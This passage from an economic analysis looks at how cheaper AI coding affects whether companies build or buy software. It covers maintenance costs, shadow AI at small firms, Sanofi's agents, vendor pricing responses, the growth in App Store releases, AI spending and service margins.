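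The usual objections to building software instead of buying it are maintenance, security, integration and support. By INSEAD Knowledge's rule of thumb, writing the code is only 10% of the job, so most of the cost would remain even if the code were free. Bun's port gives this some support, since it introduced 19 known faults that the team later fixed and went through 11 rounds of security review afterward. But AI did much of this work. Claude's security tool carried out the reviews, and when automatic tests find a new bug, Claude proposes a fix for a person to check. The other 90% is therefore getting cheaper too, though nobody has measured how fast.

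Two-thirds of small firms that use AI build their own tools, according to a survey by Pax8, a cloud software distributor, reported in *Shadow AI found in 35% of small businesses using AI* (Constantin, 2026). The survey also found unapproved AI tools at 35% of these firms, as well as unexpected bills. A tool that an employee builds without telling anyone is cheap at first, but the company may not know what data the tool can access or who will fix it when that employee leaves.

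Large companies have more to gain from replacing software with their own agents, but the change is more complicated for them. The drug maker Sanofi, with about 75,000 employees, is replacing some of its use of ServiceNow this way. 李 reports that Sanofi hopes to move 80% of certain work away from ServiceNow, other software and outside contractors, saving at least $10 million a year. Its chief digital officer said his own team had resisted the change considerably. But Sanofi is relying more on SAP, according to 龙 in *美国企业IT采购的变化*. Its agents work with SAP's to audit purchase orders, a job that a contractor in India used to do.

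A customer can also get a lower price by threatening to build its own software, even if it never does. Suppose a program costs $100,000 a year to maintain, and a seller charges each of its 1,000 customers $40,000 a year. No customer would build its own. If AI cuts the cost of maintenance to $20,000, each customer could save money by building, but the seller's maintenance cost falls to $20 per customer, so the seller can lower its price to $19,000 and keep them all. Cheaper programming would then lead to discounts, which would not appear in published prices or customer counts.

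As another defense, some sellers now meter access to their systems by customers' AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *SMBs Swap Pricey SaaS Contracts for AI-Built Apps* (2026). A company that keeps its sales records in the old software and builds only the agents may have to pay each time an agent reads those records.

Cancellations have had little visible effect on the largest sellers so far. Salesforce and its peers told The Information that renewal rates were steady, and Salesforce's revenue still grew in its latest quarter. Five lost contracts worth $100,000 each would be about 0.001% of its yearly revenue. Smaller sellers may be more exposed. Utila, a cryptocurrency software startup, reportedly canceled 10 products from small vendors and halved its software budget. It replaced them with agents and one product from another startup, Swan AI, so it mostly switched to a new seller.

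### New sellers and their customers

Startups seem to need less money now. Maruthavanan wrote in 2025 that the latest companies in his investment program had used 60% less capital than the previous year's group to find a product customers wanted. He credits cheaper AI, though he has an interest in promoting his program and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Developers released about 600,000 new apps on Apple's App Store in 2025, according to estimates by the analytics firm Sensor Tower reported in *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026). They released about 560,000 in the first half of 2026, twice as many as in the first half of 2025. But total downloads rose by only 2%, according to *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026* (Mendes, 2026). If new apps kept the same share of downloads, the average new app got about half as many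 as before. These are phone apps, and one person can publish dozens, so the figures don't show how many new software companies started or how many businesses bought from them.

Most of the increase probably comes from "vibe coding", in which a person describes an app and an AI model writes it. TechSpot's *Apple's App Store is being inundated with low-quality vibecoded apps* criticizes their quality. Still, an app with 40 users can be worth making if it took its author one evening.

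Finding customers hasn't become cheaper in the same way. One founder told Maruthavanan, "Production costs are crashing while distribution stays just as hard to crack." Software companies spend only 16% of sales on research and development, according to NYU Stern's data, so halving that spending would save a typical company 8% of sales but would not reduce the larger cost of selling and administration.

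Businesses are buying new kinds of products, however. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), citing the Menlo Ventures survey, reports that businesses will spend $176.8 billion on AI in 2026, up from $33 billion in 2025. Only 22% of that, or about $39 billion, comes from software budgets. The other $138 billion is the best sign that AI products are doing work that companies did not previously buy software for. The survey doesn't separate products that became affordable from products that became possible, such as coding agents that could not do the job in 2024.

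赵 reports that the large companies in the UBS survey generally preferred to build their main AI systems themselves and bought few AI features from the big software vendors. But they were adding small newcomers with a narrow AI product, such as CodeRabbit, to their purchasing lists.

When a product becomes cheaper for one seller to provide, it becomes cheaper for competitors too, and often for customers who could make it themselves. CatalystNeuro ran its search of 10,000 papers itself. Suppose a company sold the same service for $500, or 5 cents a paper, and spent $100 of that on inference. A customer whose programmer needed a day to set up the search would spend about $580, with $480 going to labor and $100 to inference, so buying would be slightly cheaper. If a coding agent cut the setup to an hour, doing the job in-house would cost about $160. The seller couldn't charge much more than that,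 so its gross profit would fall from $400 to about $60. To earn more, it would have to supply something the customer can't easily get, such as licensed copies of paywalled papers.
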